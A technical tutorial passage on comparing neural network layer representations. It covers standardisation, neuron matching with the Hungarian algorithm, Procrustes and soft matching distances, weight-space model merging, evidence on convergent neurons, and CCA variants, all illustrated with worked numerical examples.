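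**Standardising each neuron** subtracts its average and divides by its standard deviation, so that all neurons vary equally. It is the only fix in the table that reduces the rescaled copy's distance to 0. It also raises the changed layer's distance to 1.00, because the lost day-or-night signal now has as much weight as the cat-or-dog signal.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared standardising with several alternatives by measuring how well the similarity between words' vectors matched human judgements on 4,577 word pairs from four datasets. Standardising worked best, improving on the raw vectors everywhere except in BERT's early layers. Centring alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where a few coordinates varied too much. Removing the seven main directions of variation generally helped, but not in the final layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2. Replacing each vector's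 activations with their ranks helped in all layers, though often by less than standardising. The test is good evidence that a few coordinates can obscure useful information, but only indirect evidence about how best to compare two models, because it concerns word meanings within a single model.

Standardising discards the relative strength of the neurons. A neuron that varies by 0.001, perhaps only from noise, gets the same weight as one that varies by 10, and a neuron that never varies has to be left out because its standard deviation is zero. If the strong signals in a network are strong for a reason, as Kornblith and colleagues hold, this loses useful information. Standardising also only partly corrects a coordinate that spikes at one token in ten. The spike becomes about 3 and the other values about −0.33, so the column still mostly records which token came first.

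Standardising also makes L2 depend on the axes. Rotating both A and the changed layer by 45 degrees before standardising reduces the distance between them from 1.00 to 0.45. The rotation mixes the strong and weak signals in both neurons, so rescaling the neurons can no longer amplify the weak signal relative to the strong one. A residual stream's axes can be rotated without changing the network's function, so L2 distances after standardising partly reflect an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

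Each repair discards something different, so it is sensible to check whether a finding holds under several of them. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) did this for a geometric measure of residual streams in sixteen language models. Leaving out the special first token, scaling the token vectors or removing the main direction of variation sometimes changed the values substantially, especially for Gemma-3-12B. The main finding was that the models fall below a reference value. This still held for all sixteen after scaling the token vectors or removing the main direction, and for all but the smallest Pythia model after leaving out the first token.

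No repair in the table brings the shuffled copy's distance below 1.41, the value for unrelated layers. The repairs adjust the size of the activations but don't change which neurons are compared with each other.

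## Neuron order, and distances taken after matching neurons

The shuffled copy in the worked example is as far from layer A in L2 distance as an unrelated layer of equal norm. The same problem arises with any two networks initialised independently. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kunz and colleagues, 2021) therefore reorders or rotates one layer to bring it as close as possible to the other, then measures the remaining distance.

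### The average over all orderings

Suppose the order of B's neurons were completely random. Let BP be B with its columns reordered by a permutation matrix P. Reordering doesn't change B's norm, so

‖A − BP‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2⟨A, BP⟩,

and only the last term depends on the order. Write a_j for column j of A, which holds neuron j's activations, and b_k for column k of B. In a random ordering, a_j has a 1 in D chance of facing any particular b_k, so the average of ⟨A, BP⟩ is the sum of all the dot products a_j · b_k, divided by D. That sum equals (A1)·(B1), where A1 adds up A's columns to give the layer's total activation for each input, and B1 does the same for B. The mean squared distance over all orderings is therefore

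‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − (2/D)(A1)·(B1).

For A and its shuffled copy, both squared norms are 40 and both totals are 3h1 + h2, whose dot product with itself is 36 + 4 = 40. With D = 2, the formula gives 40 + 40 − 40 = 40. This matches the mean over the copy's two possible orderings, which are at squared distances of 0 and 80 from A.

Apart from the norms, this average depends only on each input's total activation, summed over neurons. For a centred layer A of 4,096 equally strong, uncorrelated neurons, the mean squared distance to an exact copy with its neurons in random order is 1.9995‖A‖², compared with 2‖A‖² for an unrelated layer of the same norm. The squared distance for any one random order is rarely far from the mean, because on average only one neuron keeps its place, however wide the layer is.

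### One-to-one matching

The one-to-one matching distance is the smallest L2 distance obtainable by reordering one layer's neurons:

d_match(A, B) = min ‖A − BP‖ over all permutations P.

The computation has four steps:

1. For every neuron in A and every neuron in B, calculate the cost of pairing them, ‖a_j − b_k‖². This gives a D × D table.
2. Choose D cells of the table, one in each row and one in each column, so that their sum is as small as possible. This is the *linear assignment problem*.
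3. Reorder B's neurons according to the chosen pairs.
4. Take the square root of the sum. This is the remaining distance.

The procedure works because the squared L2 distance is a sum over matched pairs of neurons, and each pair's term doesn't depend on how the other neurons are matched. The same is true of the L1 distance, and of the p-th power of any Lp distance with finite p. The L∞ distance needs a different algorithm because it depends only on the pair with the largest difference.

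For A and its shuffled copy, the costs are:

| | Copy's neuron 1 (h2) | Copy's neuron 2 (3h1) |
|---|---|---|
| A's neuron 1 (3h1) | 40 | 0 |
| A's neuron 2 (h2) | 0 | 40 |

Pairing the neurons by index costs 80 and crossing them costs 0, so the matched distance is 0.

Nobody can try every ordering of a wide layer, and choosing the cheapest pair first can go wrong. Suppose three neurons in each layer have these costs:

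| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| a2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| a3 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Starting with the cheapest pair, a1 and b1, leaves at best 6 + 6 for the other two, a total of 13. The Hungarian algorithm finds the true minimum by subtracting constants. Every assignment uses exactly one cell from each row, so subtracting a number from a whole row lowers every total equally and can't change which assignment is best. The same holds for columns. Subtracting each row's minimum (1, 2 and 5) and then each column's minimum (0, 1 and 1) leaves:

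| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| a2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| a3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

No entry is negative, so no assignment can have a lower total than one made entirely of zeros. Here, the zeros pair a1 with b2, a2 with b1 and a3 with b3, whose original entries sum to 2 + 2 + 6 = 10. When the zeros don't yet allow a full assignment, the algorithm makes further subtractions and additions until they do. Williams and colleagues use a faster, related algorithm by Jonker and Volgenant. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so a layer twice as wide takes up to eight times as long.

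Reordering neurons doesn't change their norms, so the matching with the smallest total squared distance also has the largest sum of dot products between paired neurons. Strongly active neurons therefore influence the matching most. If each neuron is standardised first, the algorithm instead maximises the average correlation between paired neurons.

Matching can also find agreement by chance. If two layers of 4,096 neurons are unrelated and a researcher uses 100 inputs, the best partner for a typical neuron will have a correlation of about 0.35 with it. With 10,000 inputs, this falls to about 0.04. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the matching on some inputs and measuring the distance on others.

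### Layers of different widths

One-to-one matching requires equally many neurons in both layers. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, remove this restriction by allowing fractional matches. They compare the problem to transporting goods between warehouses. If A has D_A neurons and B has D_B, each neuron in A holds 1/D_A of the goods and each neuron in B must receive 1/D_B. A neuron can split its share among several partners. With T_jk as the amount sent from a_j to b_k, the soft matching distance is the square root of the smallest possible value of

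Σ T_jk ‖a_j − b_k‖².

For equal widths, splitting brings no advantage, and the result is the one-to-one distance divided by √D.

For example, suppose layer A has neurons 3h1 and h2, and another layer has 3h1 and two copies of h2. Each neuron has a weight of 1/2 in A and 1/3 in the other layer. Of the 1/2 on A's 3h1, 1/3 is matched to the other layer's 3h1 at a distance of 0. The remaining 1/6 must be matched to a copy of h2, at a squared distance of 40, so the distance between the layers is √(40/6) = 2.58. If the other layer had two copies of each neuron, the distance would be 0, because soft matching compares the proportions in which different kinds of neuron occur.

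A simpler method, called *semi-matching*, pairs each neuron in one layer with its best match in the other, even if several neurons share the same match. This tends to make wide layers look similar to everything. Take a layer with the single neuron h1, another with the single neuron h2, and a third with both. Semi-matching gives the first two layers a correlation of 1 with the third, although they have zero correlation with each other. Khosla and Williams construct a larger example of the same kind, in which soft matching gives the more sensible value of 0.5.

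### Allowing rotations

The Procrustes distance replaces permutations with all orthogonal matrices:

d_Proc(A, B) = min ‖A − BQ‖ over all orthogonal Q.

There are infinitely many rotations to search, but the minimum has an exact formula. Since Q preserves norms, the task is to make ⟨A, BQ⟩ as large as possible. This number is the trace of AᵀBQ, the sum of its diagonal entries. AᵀB is a D × D table of dot products between A's neurons and B's. Its singular value decomposition writes it as USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S is diagonal with non-negative entries, the singular values. Choosing Q = VUᵀ makes the trace equal to the sum of the singular values, and no other orthogonal matrix makes it larger. This sum is the *nuclear norm*, written ‖AᵀB‖_*, and so

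d_Proc(A, B)² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2‖AᵀB‖_*.

This last formula also works for layers of different widths.

For A and the rotated copy, the singular values of AᵀB are 36 and 4. The squared distance is 40 + 40 − 80 = 0, as it should be for a rotation. For the changed layer, with neurons 3h1 and h3, the only non-zero entry of AᵀB is the dot product of 3h1 with itself, 36. The squared distance is 40 + 40 − 72 = 8, so the distance is 2.83. Rotation can't reduce this distance because h3 is orthogonal to both of A's neurons.

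Every permutation matrix is orthogonal, so the Procrustes distance never exceeds the one-to-one matching distance, which never exceeds the unmatched L2 distance. The doubled copy remains at a distance of 6.32 under both matching methods, because neither reordering nor rotating changes a layer's size. Centring both layers and dividing each by its Frobenius norm first makes the Procrustes distance ignore offsets and isotropic scaling as well.

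### Allowing each neuron its own scale

Godfrey and colleagues designed G-ReLU-Procrustes for ReLU layers, which keep the same function when their neurons are reordered or individually rescaled by positive factors. G-ReLU is the set of these changes. G-ReLU-Procrustes closely resembles one-to-one matching but also ignores each neuron's scale. One way to do this is to scale every neuron's column to length 1 before matching, as in the last column of the following table.

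| Distance from A | One-to-one matching | Procrustes | Procrustes, norms divided out | Neurons scaled, then matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled copy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated copy | 4.84 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Doubled copy | 6.32 | 6.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled copy | 16 | 16 | 0.89 | 0 |
| Changed layer | 2.83 | 2.83 | 0.45 | 1.00 |

The last two columns give distances relative to the norm of the scaled matrix. The changed layer is furthest from A only in the last column, at 1.00, and the rotated copy is almost as far away there. After dividing by the norms, allowing rotations doesn't bring the rescaled copy or the changed layer any closer to A.

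For layers with GELU activations, only permutations of the neurons preserve the function, so scaling each neuron to length 1 discards differences that matter. Neurons that are always zero need separate treatment because they can't be scaled to length 1.

### Which of these are true metrics

A distance is a *metric* if it is zero only between equivalent layers, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality. Williams and colleagues prove that minimising the L2 distance over a set of linear transformations gives a metric under two conditions. The transformations must form a group, meaning that undoing one or combining two gives another in the set, and each must leave all distances unchanged. Permutations and orthogonal matrices meet both conditions. One-to-one matching distance is therefore a metric if layers that differ only in neuron order count as equivalent, and Procrustes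 distance is a metric if layers that differ only by a rotation or reflection do.

Minimising over rescalings would not give a metric, because the distance could depend on which layer is rescaled. For example, suppose two unrelated centred layers have norms of 10 and 1. If the second can be multiplied by any positive factor to fit the first, the best fit shrinks it almost to zero, which leaves a distance of 10. Shrinking the first to fit the second leaves a distance of 1. Scaling every neuron to length 1 beforehand avoids this asymmetry, because the minimisation then runs only over permutations, and the result is a metric.

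Soft matching distance is also symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, because it is a Wasserstein distance, a standard distance between distributions. Squared distances and average correlations after matching are not metrics, but the angle whose cosine is the best matched cosine similarity is a metric, by a second theorem in the same paper.

### Matching every layer of a network

Some researchers match neurons so that they can merge two networks by averaging their weights. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) reorder one network's neurons so that every mixture of the two networks' weights also performs well. They measure success by the *loss barrier*, the largest amount by which the error on the straight line between the two sets of weights exceeds the average error at its ends.

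Their *activation matching* applies one-to-one matching to each layer separately. It records the activations in a single pass over all or part of the training data. The layers' assignment problems are independent, so each can be solved exactly.

Their *weight matching* needs no data at all. If two neurons have similar incoming and outgoing weights, they probably do similar work. But a neuron's incoming weights form a list with one number for each neuron in the previous layer, so comparing two such lists requires that layer to be in matching order already. With W_l as the weights of layer l and P_l as its permutation, the aim is to minimise

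Σ ‖W_l(A) − P_(l−1)ᵀ W_l(B) P_l‖²

over all permutations at once. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard for networks with more than one hidden layer, so no efficient exact method is likely to exist. They settle for an approximation. The algorithm picks a layer, holds the permutations of all the others fixed, and solves an ordinary assignment problem for that layer alone. It then moves on to another layer, visiting them in random order, until nothing changes. This took only seconds for every model they tested.

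On small fully connected networks that classify images, the two methods lowered the barrier about equally. A third method, which learns the permutations by training the averaged network, did best but took far more computation. For measuring distances between activations, weight matching has the advantage of not using the inputs, so it cannot fit chance correlations in them.

Residual connections restrict the choice of permutations because they add vectors coordinate by coordinate. If the stream holds XP and a block adds F(X)P′, the sum equals (X + F(X))P only if P′ = P. Otherwise the block's fifth output may be added to what was originally the stream's ninth coordinate. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, therefore apply the same permutation to all layers that feed into one residual stream. Hidden neurons inside a block can have their own permutation.

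If a researcher matches the stream separately at each of 30 layers, the 30 permutations will usually differ, and no single reordering of the network can then achieve all 30 distances. Adding the 30 cost tables together and solving one assignment problem gives the best shared permutation. The total distance under it is at least as large as the total from separate matching. A transformer's stream may also permit rotations, in which case a permutation is more restrictive than necessary.

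### Where matching falls short

Some pairs of networks can't be merged under any ordering. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two small classifiers with four possible permutations between them, and all four leave a barrier. They conclude that when merging succeeds, it does so because of how training finds solutions, since the architecture alone doesn't guarantee it.

Trained networks usually match only approximately. Jordan and colleagues report that the activations of matched neurons typically have a correlation of about 0.4. If all neurons are standardised, this corresponds to a distance of √(2 − 0.8) = 1.10 times the layer's norm, compared with 1.41 for unrelated layers. The mismatch also damages merged networks. Averaging two signals of equal variance with a correlation of 0.4 leaves only 70% of that variance, and this reduction compounds with depth until the last layers barely respond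 to the input. Restoring the original variances in a merged ResNet50 reduced the barrier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, from 76% to 20%.

Horioka, Chiba and Uranishi (2026) show in *Progressive Permutation Alignment with Temperature-Controlled Spectral Sharpening* that it is much easier to undo a known shuffle than to match independently trained networks. They shuffled the neurons of several image classifiers and of NeRFs, networks that each store a three-dimensional scene and can render it from any viewpoint. Weight matching and their own algorithm both restored every neuron to its original position. They then aligned pairs of NeRFs trained from different random weights, averaged the weights of each pair, and compared the images rendered by the averaged network with the correct ones. The table gives the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where higher is better.

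| Alignment before averaging | Image quality (dB) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.2 |
| Weight matching | 11.1 |
| Horioka and colleagues' method | 14.4 |
| Activation matching | 16.2 |

Their method works through the layers from input to output, starting with soft correspondences and gradually sharpening them into a permutation. This avoids committing early to a wrong match that would cause errors in matching the next layer. Activation matching still did better, presumably because it uses the neurons' responses to actual inputs, but obtaining those responses takes much more computation. The experiment used one pair of random seeds on eight synthetic scenes, so the exact ranking may not hold for other networks.

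Other recent methods do not pair every neuron with its most similar counterpart. *Partial Fusion of Neural Networks* (2026) merges only the most similar neurons and keeps the rest separate. *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) looks for the ordering in which one model's weights interfere least with the other's features. An ordering chosen that way may be good for merging, but it shouldn't be taken as evidence that the paired neurons do the same thing.

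With more than two networks, pairwise matchings can be inconsistent, because matching X to Y and Y to Z may pair different neurons than matching X directly to Z. *Model Merging* (2026), an overview, notes that most permutation methods work pairwise, with one model as the reference. To avoid favouring any one model, *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes each hidden neuron by its incoming and outgoing weights, averages these descriptions across the models, matches every model to the average, and repeats.

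### Whether the same neurons recur

A good matching would bring two networks close together if training tended to produce the same neurons every time, but rotation would be necessary if training only tended to produce the same subspaces, meaning the same set of weighted sums spread over different neurons.

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) made an early attempt to find out. They trained four networks modelled on AlexNet, an image classifier, on ImageNet, starting each from different random weights. All four reached just under 59% accuracy. They then calculated the correlation between every pair of channels at the same layer, using the whole validation set, and compared one-to-one matching with semi-matching.

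In the first layer, many channels had an almost exact counterpart in the other network, with semi-matched correlations of nearly 1, but for others the correlation was as low as about 0.3. One-to-one matching and semi-matching chose the same partner for most channels. Where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often much less correlated. Li and colleagues suggest that this happens when two networks use different numbers of neurons for the same subspace. If one network has six channels for faces and the other has five, one-to-one matching pairs the sixth with an almost unrelated channel. The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. Replacing correlation with mutual information, which also detects nonlinear relationships, left seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer unchanged.

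Godfrey and colleagues tested how well neurons match by connecting the early layers of one small image network to the later layers of another and measuring the combined network's accuracy. The connection could only reorder the neurons and rescale them by positive factors. In 32 pairs of networks with an average accuracy of 91.3%, the combined network lost less than about 10% accuracy at most layers. The loss was clearly smaller with an unrestricted linear connection, so the networks are not simply reordered and rescaled versions of each other.

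The most extensive comparison is by Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*. They trained pairs of ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks, all convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-100 and on ImageNet. The two networks in each pair differed only in their random seed. For each channel, they recorded only the activation at the centre of the image grid, which saves computation but may underestimate agreement between features that are slightly displaced. They fitted three kinds of map from one network's layer to the other's: a permutation, an orthogonal matrix and an unrestricted linear map. The score is the correlation between the mapped and actual activations, averaged over five splits of the data.

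As expected, the linear maps scored highest and the permutations lowest. But linear maps improved only modestly on orthogonal ones, so once rotations are allowed, stretching individual directions adds little. Agreement weakened with depth under all three kinds of map.

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the original neurons had any special status by randomly rotating one layer and matching its neurons again. If only subspaces recurred, the rotation would make no difference. The table shows the lowest and highest permutation scores across each network's layers.

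| Network and training data | Original neurons | After random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 0.247–0.752 | 0.215–0.689 |
| ResNet50, CIFAR-100 | 0.254–0.828 | 0.242–0.828 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-100 | 0.277–0.769 | 0.239–0.661 |
| VGG19, CIFAR-100 | 0.273–0.758 | 0.231–0.684 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.202–0.721 | 0.154–0.581 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.225–0.791 | 0.143–0.739 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 0.288–0.746 | 0.181–0.599 |
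| VGG19, ImageNet | 0.292–0.799 | 0.171–0.562 |

Rotation lowered the score in almost every layer. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, the paper reports differences of 10% to 202% depending on the layer. These percentages are evidently relative to the rotated score, since no positive score can fall by 202%. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the networks share individual axes as well as overall structure.

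Scores still reached up to 0.83 after a random rotation mixed the neurons, so a high permutation score alone is weak evidence that individual neurons recur. Such a score can arise whenever a layer's activations vary mainly along a few directions, because most neurons then carry the same signals, whichever axes one chooses. The evidence for recurring neurons is the gap between the two columns, which is often small on CIFAR-100 and larger on ImageNet.

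Khosla and Williams found a similar gap when they gradually rotated the axes. The soft-matching score between ResNet20s with different seeds fell steadily as the rotation increased, as did the scores between a ResNet20 and a VGG16 and between networks trained on different datasets.

Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found contrary evidence in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, which used untrained networks as the baseline. At all but the narrowest widths, matched neurons agreed better between two random networks than between two trained ones. The agreement also stayed nearly constant as they widened ResNet20 up to 32 times, although the loss barrier after matching fell. The barrier fell with width even without matching, and averaging a trained network with a random one also did less harm in wide networks. Easier merging in wide networks is therefore largely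 a sign of robustness to noise, and is weak evidence that their neurons correspond.

These findings are compatible. Untrained layers can agree well because they pass on the strongest variations in the images, which all networks receive, while training adds more specialised features that differ between runs. These added features can still align better with individual neurons than with arbitrary mixtures of them, which the rotation test detects. In convolutional networks, then, individual neurons recur more often than expected by chance, but much less reliably than the subspaces they span.

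The evidence for recurring neurons is weaker in transformers. Kapoor and colleagues repeated the rotation test on vision transformers, using the classification token at each layer, and found no difference between original and rotated axes. They attribute this to the architecture. Where they measured may matter just as much, because that token's vector belongs to the residual stream, where no activation function acts on individual coordinates. Testing the hidden neurons of the feed-forward blocks could give a different result. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, orthogonal maps again did nearly as well as linear ones and better than permutations, and agreement did not weaken with depth.

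The audit also compared pairs of networks during training. Most of the agreement under orthogonal maps appeared within the first epoch (one pass through the training data), long before accuracy peaked. This suggests that the agreement comes more from the images and the architecture than from the finished solution. On 17 sets of altered images, such as sketches and silhouettes, the early layers agreed about as well as on ordinary photographs, but the later layers diverged.

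Brown and colleagues trained one network, copied its first blocks into a second, froze them, and trained the rest of the second network from new random weights. Freezing only two blocks significantly increased the agreement between matched neurons in the two networks' later layers, both in a convolutional network and in a vision transformer. In the convolutional network, feeding one network's activations directly into the other's later layers, without reordering the neurons, also worked better.

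## Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares the subspaces that two layers' neurons span, without matching individual neurons. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues first applied it to the layers of deep networks in *SVCCA* (2017), about eighty years after Hotelling introduced the method.

### Finding the correlations

For two activation matrices A and B, the procedure is:

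1. Centre both matrices.
2. Choose weights v for A's neurons and w for B's neurons so that the sums Av and Bw have the highest possible correlation. This is the first canonical correlation, ρ₁.
3. Choose another pair of sums with the highest possible correlation, considering only sums that are uncorrelated with those already found in the same layer. This gives ρ₂. Continue until the narrower layer runs out of directions.
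4. Average the correlations, or average their squares.

A formula replaces the search. Let Q_A be an orthonormal basis for A, meaning a matrix whose columns have length 1, are uncorrelated, and allow exactly the same weighted sums as A's neurons. If no neuron in A is a weighted sum of the others, one choice is Q_A = A(AᵀA)^(−1/2). Every weighted sum of length 1 can then be written as Q_A u in the first layer and Q_B v in the second, where u and v also have length 1. The correlation between the two sums is uᵀ(Q_AᵀQ_B)v. Its maximum is the largest singular value of Q_AᵀQ_B, and the other singular values are the remaining canonical correlations. If A is the narrower layer, with D_A neurons, then

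mean correlation = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖_* / D_A,

mean squared correlation = ‖Q_AᵀQ_B‖² / D_A.

The first formula contains the nuclear norm, which also appears in the Procrustes distance. For two layers of equal width D, the squared Procrustes distance between Q_A and Q_B is 2D(1 − mean correlation). CCA is therefore a Procrustes comparison that first makes all directions within each layer equally strong.

In the worked example, h1, h2 and h3 each have length 2, so Q_A has the columns h1/2 and h2/2. The neurons in the shuffled, doubled, rotated and rescaled copies have the same set of weighted sums as those in A, so the same basis works for each copy. Both correlations are 1, and all four copies score 1. None of the distances in the previous sections is zero for all four copies. Standardising, for example, leaves the correlation of −0.8 between the rotated copy's two neurons, while CCA removes both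 this correlation and differences in strength.

For the changed layer, the basis is h1/2 and h3/2. The canonical correlations are 1 and 0, so their mean and the mean of their squares are both 0.5.

### The case for ignoring linear changes

CCA is invariant to every invertible linear transformation, and centring also makes it ignore constant offsets. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) consider this especially suitable for neural networks because the linear transformation that usually follows a layer could undo such changes before the network uses the activations.

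This argument is strongest for the last hidden layer. Many classifiers and language models assign each possible output y a score f(x)·g(y), where f(x) is the last hidden layer's activation vector for input x and g(y) is a learned vector for that output. A softmax then converts the scores to probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem about these models. Subtracting the log-probability of one fixed output y₀ leaves

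log p(y|x) − log p(y₀|x) = f(x)·(g(y) − g(y₀)).

If two models give the same probabilities for every input, the right-hand sides must be equal for every y. With D linearly independent differences g(y) − g(y₀), these equations determine f as a linear function of the other model's f. The function is invertible if the activation vectors also vary in all D directions. CCA then gives exactly 1, whereas a measure invariant only to rotations may not. The theorem requires more possible outputs than neurons in the layer. GPT-2, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, easily satisfies this, but a ten-class classifier does so only if its last hidden layer has at most nine neurons.

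The result does not extend to models whose predictions are only close. Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models by rearranging the clusters that the classes form in activation space, then lengthen the output vectors. As the vectors lengthen, both models assign probabilities close to 1 to the same answers, but no linear map relates their activations. The researchers also found substantial dissimilarity between some similarly accurate models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Two models can therefore have a low CCA score even when they make almost the same predictions.

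Invariance to linear changes is also useful for ReLU layers, where each neuron can be rescaled separately without changing the network's function. Armenta (2026) examined such rescalings in large pretrained image networks in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*. None of the eight similarity measures that returned a value was exactly invariant to them, though plain CCA would be. But CCA also ignores many linear changes to the activations that no adjustment of the preceding weights could produce, because the ReLU comes between the weights and the activations.

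### Weak directions count as much as strong ones

Because CCA makes all directions equally strong, its score doesn't depend on whether a layer has lost a strong signal or a weak one. A layer that keeps A's weak day-or-night neuron h2 but replaces the strong cat-or-dog neuron 3h1 with 3h3 loses the signal that makes up 90% of A's variance. The changed layer loses only the signal that makes up the other 10%, yet both layers have a mean CCA of 0.5 with A. The score would still be 0.5 if the changed layer differed from A only in a neuron with an amplitude of 0.001.

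In a real layer, many weak directions may be mostly noise. Morcos and colleagues compared layers at different points in training with their final state, and found that many canonical correlations were still changing long after the network's performance levelled off. They also compared a layer early in training with the same layer halfway through, and separated the 100 best-matched directions from the 100 worst-matched. The best-matched directions remained stable for the rest of training, while the others soon became uncorrelated with the layer. An unweighted mean of the canonical correlations gives both groups equal weight, so it tends to underestimate how much of the useful signal two layers share.

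CCA ignores how much variance lies along each direction, which can be informative. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten transformers to translate English into German. Each sublayer multiplies its channels by learned factors before the attention or feed-forward step. This multiplication doesn't change CCA scores. CKA weights directions by their variance, and its scores form a checkerboard pattern after the multiplication because attention sublayers resemble other attention sublayers more than feed-forward ones. The pattern recurs across networks, so the factors are evidently not arbitrary.

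### Layers wider than the number of inputs

The worked example also makes CCA look better at telling layers apart than it is. After centring, any pattern over four inputs is a combination of h1, h2 and h3, so it lies in a three-dimensional space. A layer with two uncorrelated neurons spans a plane through the origin of that space, and any two such planes share at least a line. At least one canonical correlation is therefore 1, and the changed layer's 0.5 is the lowest possible score. With three linearly independent neurons in each layer, every score would be 1.

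Kornblith and colleagues prove a general version for any similarity measure s that is invariant to invertible linear transformations. Let X and Y be two N × D activation matrices of rank N, the highest rank possible for N inputs, so that D is at least N. Then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z) for every layer Z. The proof constructs an invertible matrix that turns X into Y:

1. The N rows of X are linearly independent. Add D − N more rows that are orthogonal to them and linearly independent of each other. The result, X⁺, is square and invertible. Extend Y to Y⁺ in the same way.
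2. Let M = (X⁺)⁻¹Y⁺. This matrix is invertible, and X⁺M = Y⁺.
3. The first N rows of that equation are XM = Y. Since s ignores M, s(X, Z) = s(XM, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Setting Z = X gives s(Y, X) = s(X, X), so Y scores as similar to X as X does to itself. This holds even if one network is fully trained and the other has random weights. Weighted sums of the neurons in a layer this wide can produce any pattern over the inputs, so a measure that ignores how strong or easily readable each pattern is cannot distinguish such layers. Centring lowers the maximum rank to N − 1, and the same argument then applies to layers with at least N − 1 neurons.

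Scores rise well before this limit. If two layers are unrelated and the second has D_B neurons, their expected mean squared correlation over N inputs is about D_B/(N − 1). For 512 neurons, this is 0.51 with 1,000 inputs and 0.05 with 10,000. A CCA score is therefore hard to interpret without the width and the number of inputs. Comparing it with the score for shuffled inputs is a useful check.

Flattened convolutional layers are especially likely to have more columns than examples. A layer with 64 channels on a 32-by-32 grid has 65,536 columns, while CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Kornblith and colleagues find it unnatural that comparing two networks could require more examples than training them did. Treating each image position as a separate example avoids the problem by leaving one column per channel, although neighbouring positions are not independent.

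### What gradient descent does with a rescaled layer

A linear readout illustrates Kornblith and colleagues' further objection, that gradient descent is itself sensitive to linear changes. Suppose the readout starts with zero weights and learns by gradient descent on the mean squared error. If the neurons are uncorrelated, then at each step the remaining error for a neuron's signal shrinks by the factor

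1 − ηλ,

where η is the learning rate and λ is the neuron's mean squared activation. In layer A, λ is 9 for the animal and 1 for the light. With η = 0.01, 15% of the error for the animal remains after 20 steps, but 82% of the error for the light. In the rescaled copy, λ is 81 for the light, so the readout learns the light almost perfectly in the same 20 steps while its progress on the animal is unchanged. CCA gives these layers a perfect score even though a later layer would learn different things from them first.

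Rotating a layer has no such effect in the linear case. For neural networks whose initial weights favour no direction, a fixed rotation of the activations leaves the distribution of training paths unchanged. The objection is persuasive for questions about learning, but less so for questions about which signals a linear readout can extract from a trained layer, since suitable weights can recover a weak signal as well as a strong one if noise and numerical precision permit.

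### Removing the weak directions first

Raghu and colleagues introduced singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which removes each layer's low-variance directions before applying CCA. It applies singular value decomposition to each centred layer, keeps the strongest directions until they explain 99% of the variance, and averages the correlations that CCA finds between the two reduced layers.

They take the first step because correlations alone cannot show how many directions matter. Suppose one layer has 50 dimensions and another has 200, of which 50 match the first layer perfectly. The canonical correlations would be the same whether the other 150 were noise or useful signals.

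Because of the cut-off, SVCCA is not invariant to linear transformations unless it keeps the same subspace before and after the transformation. Suppose one layer has neurons 3h1 and 0.02h2, and a rescaled version has 0.02h1 and 3h2. Plain CCA gives these a score of 1. SVCCA gives 0 because it keeps only h1 from the first and h2 from the second. It remains invariant to rotations, isotropic scaling and constant offsets. In the worked example itself, the weaker direction always carries 10% of the variance, so SVCCA keeps both directions and its scores equal those of CCA.

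Raghu and colleagues also made the calculation practical for flattened convolutional layers by applying a Fourier transform to each channel, which leaves the canonical correlations unchanged. If the dataset includes every shifted version of each image and the layers treat opposite edges of the grid as joined, the transformed covariance matrix splits into small blocks. For 64 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix is replaced by 64 blocks of 64 by 64.

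### Weighting the correlations

Projection-weighted CCA keeps all the correlations but gives more weight to those that account for more of the layer's activity. Let q_i be the weighted sum of A's neurons that belongs to the i-th canonical correlation, scaled to length 1. Morcos and colleagues define its weight as

α_i = Σ |q_i · a_j|,

where a_j is neuron j's column in A and the sum runs over all A's neurons. The score is Σ α_i ρ_i / Σ α_i. For A and the changed layer, q₁ is h1/2 and q₂ is h2/2, with weights of 6 and 2. The score is 6/8 = 0.75.

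The table compares projection-weighted CCA with the plain mean of the correlations and with linear regression, which measures how much of layer A's variance a weighted sum of the other layer's neurons can predict. Kornblith and colleagues show that squaring both its correlations and its dot products gives exactly the regression result.

| Layer compared with A | Correlations | Mean CCA | Projection-weighted CCA | Share of A's variance predicted |
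|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four copies | 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Changed layer (3h1, h3) | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Strong neuron replaced (3h3, h2) | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.1 |

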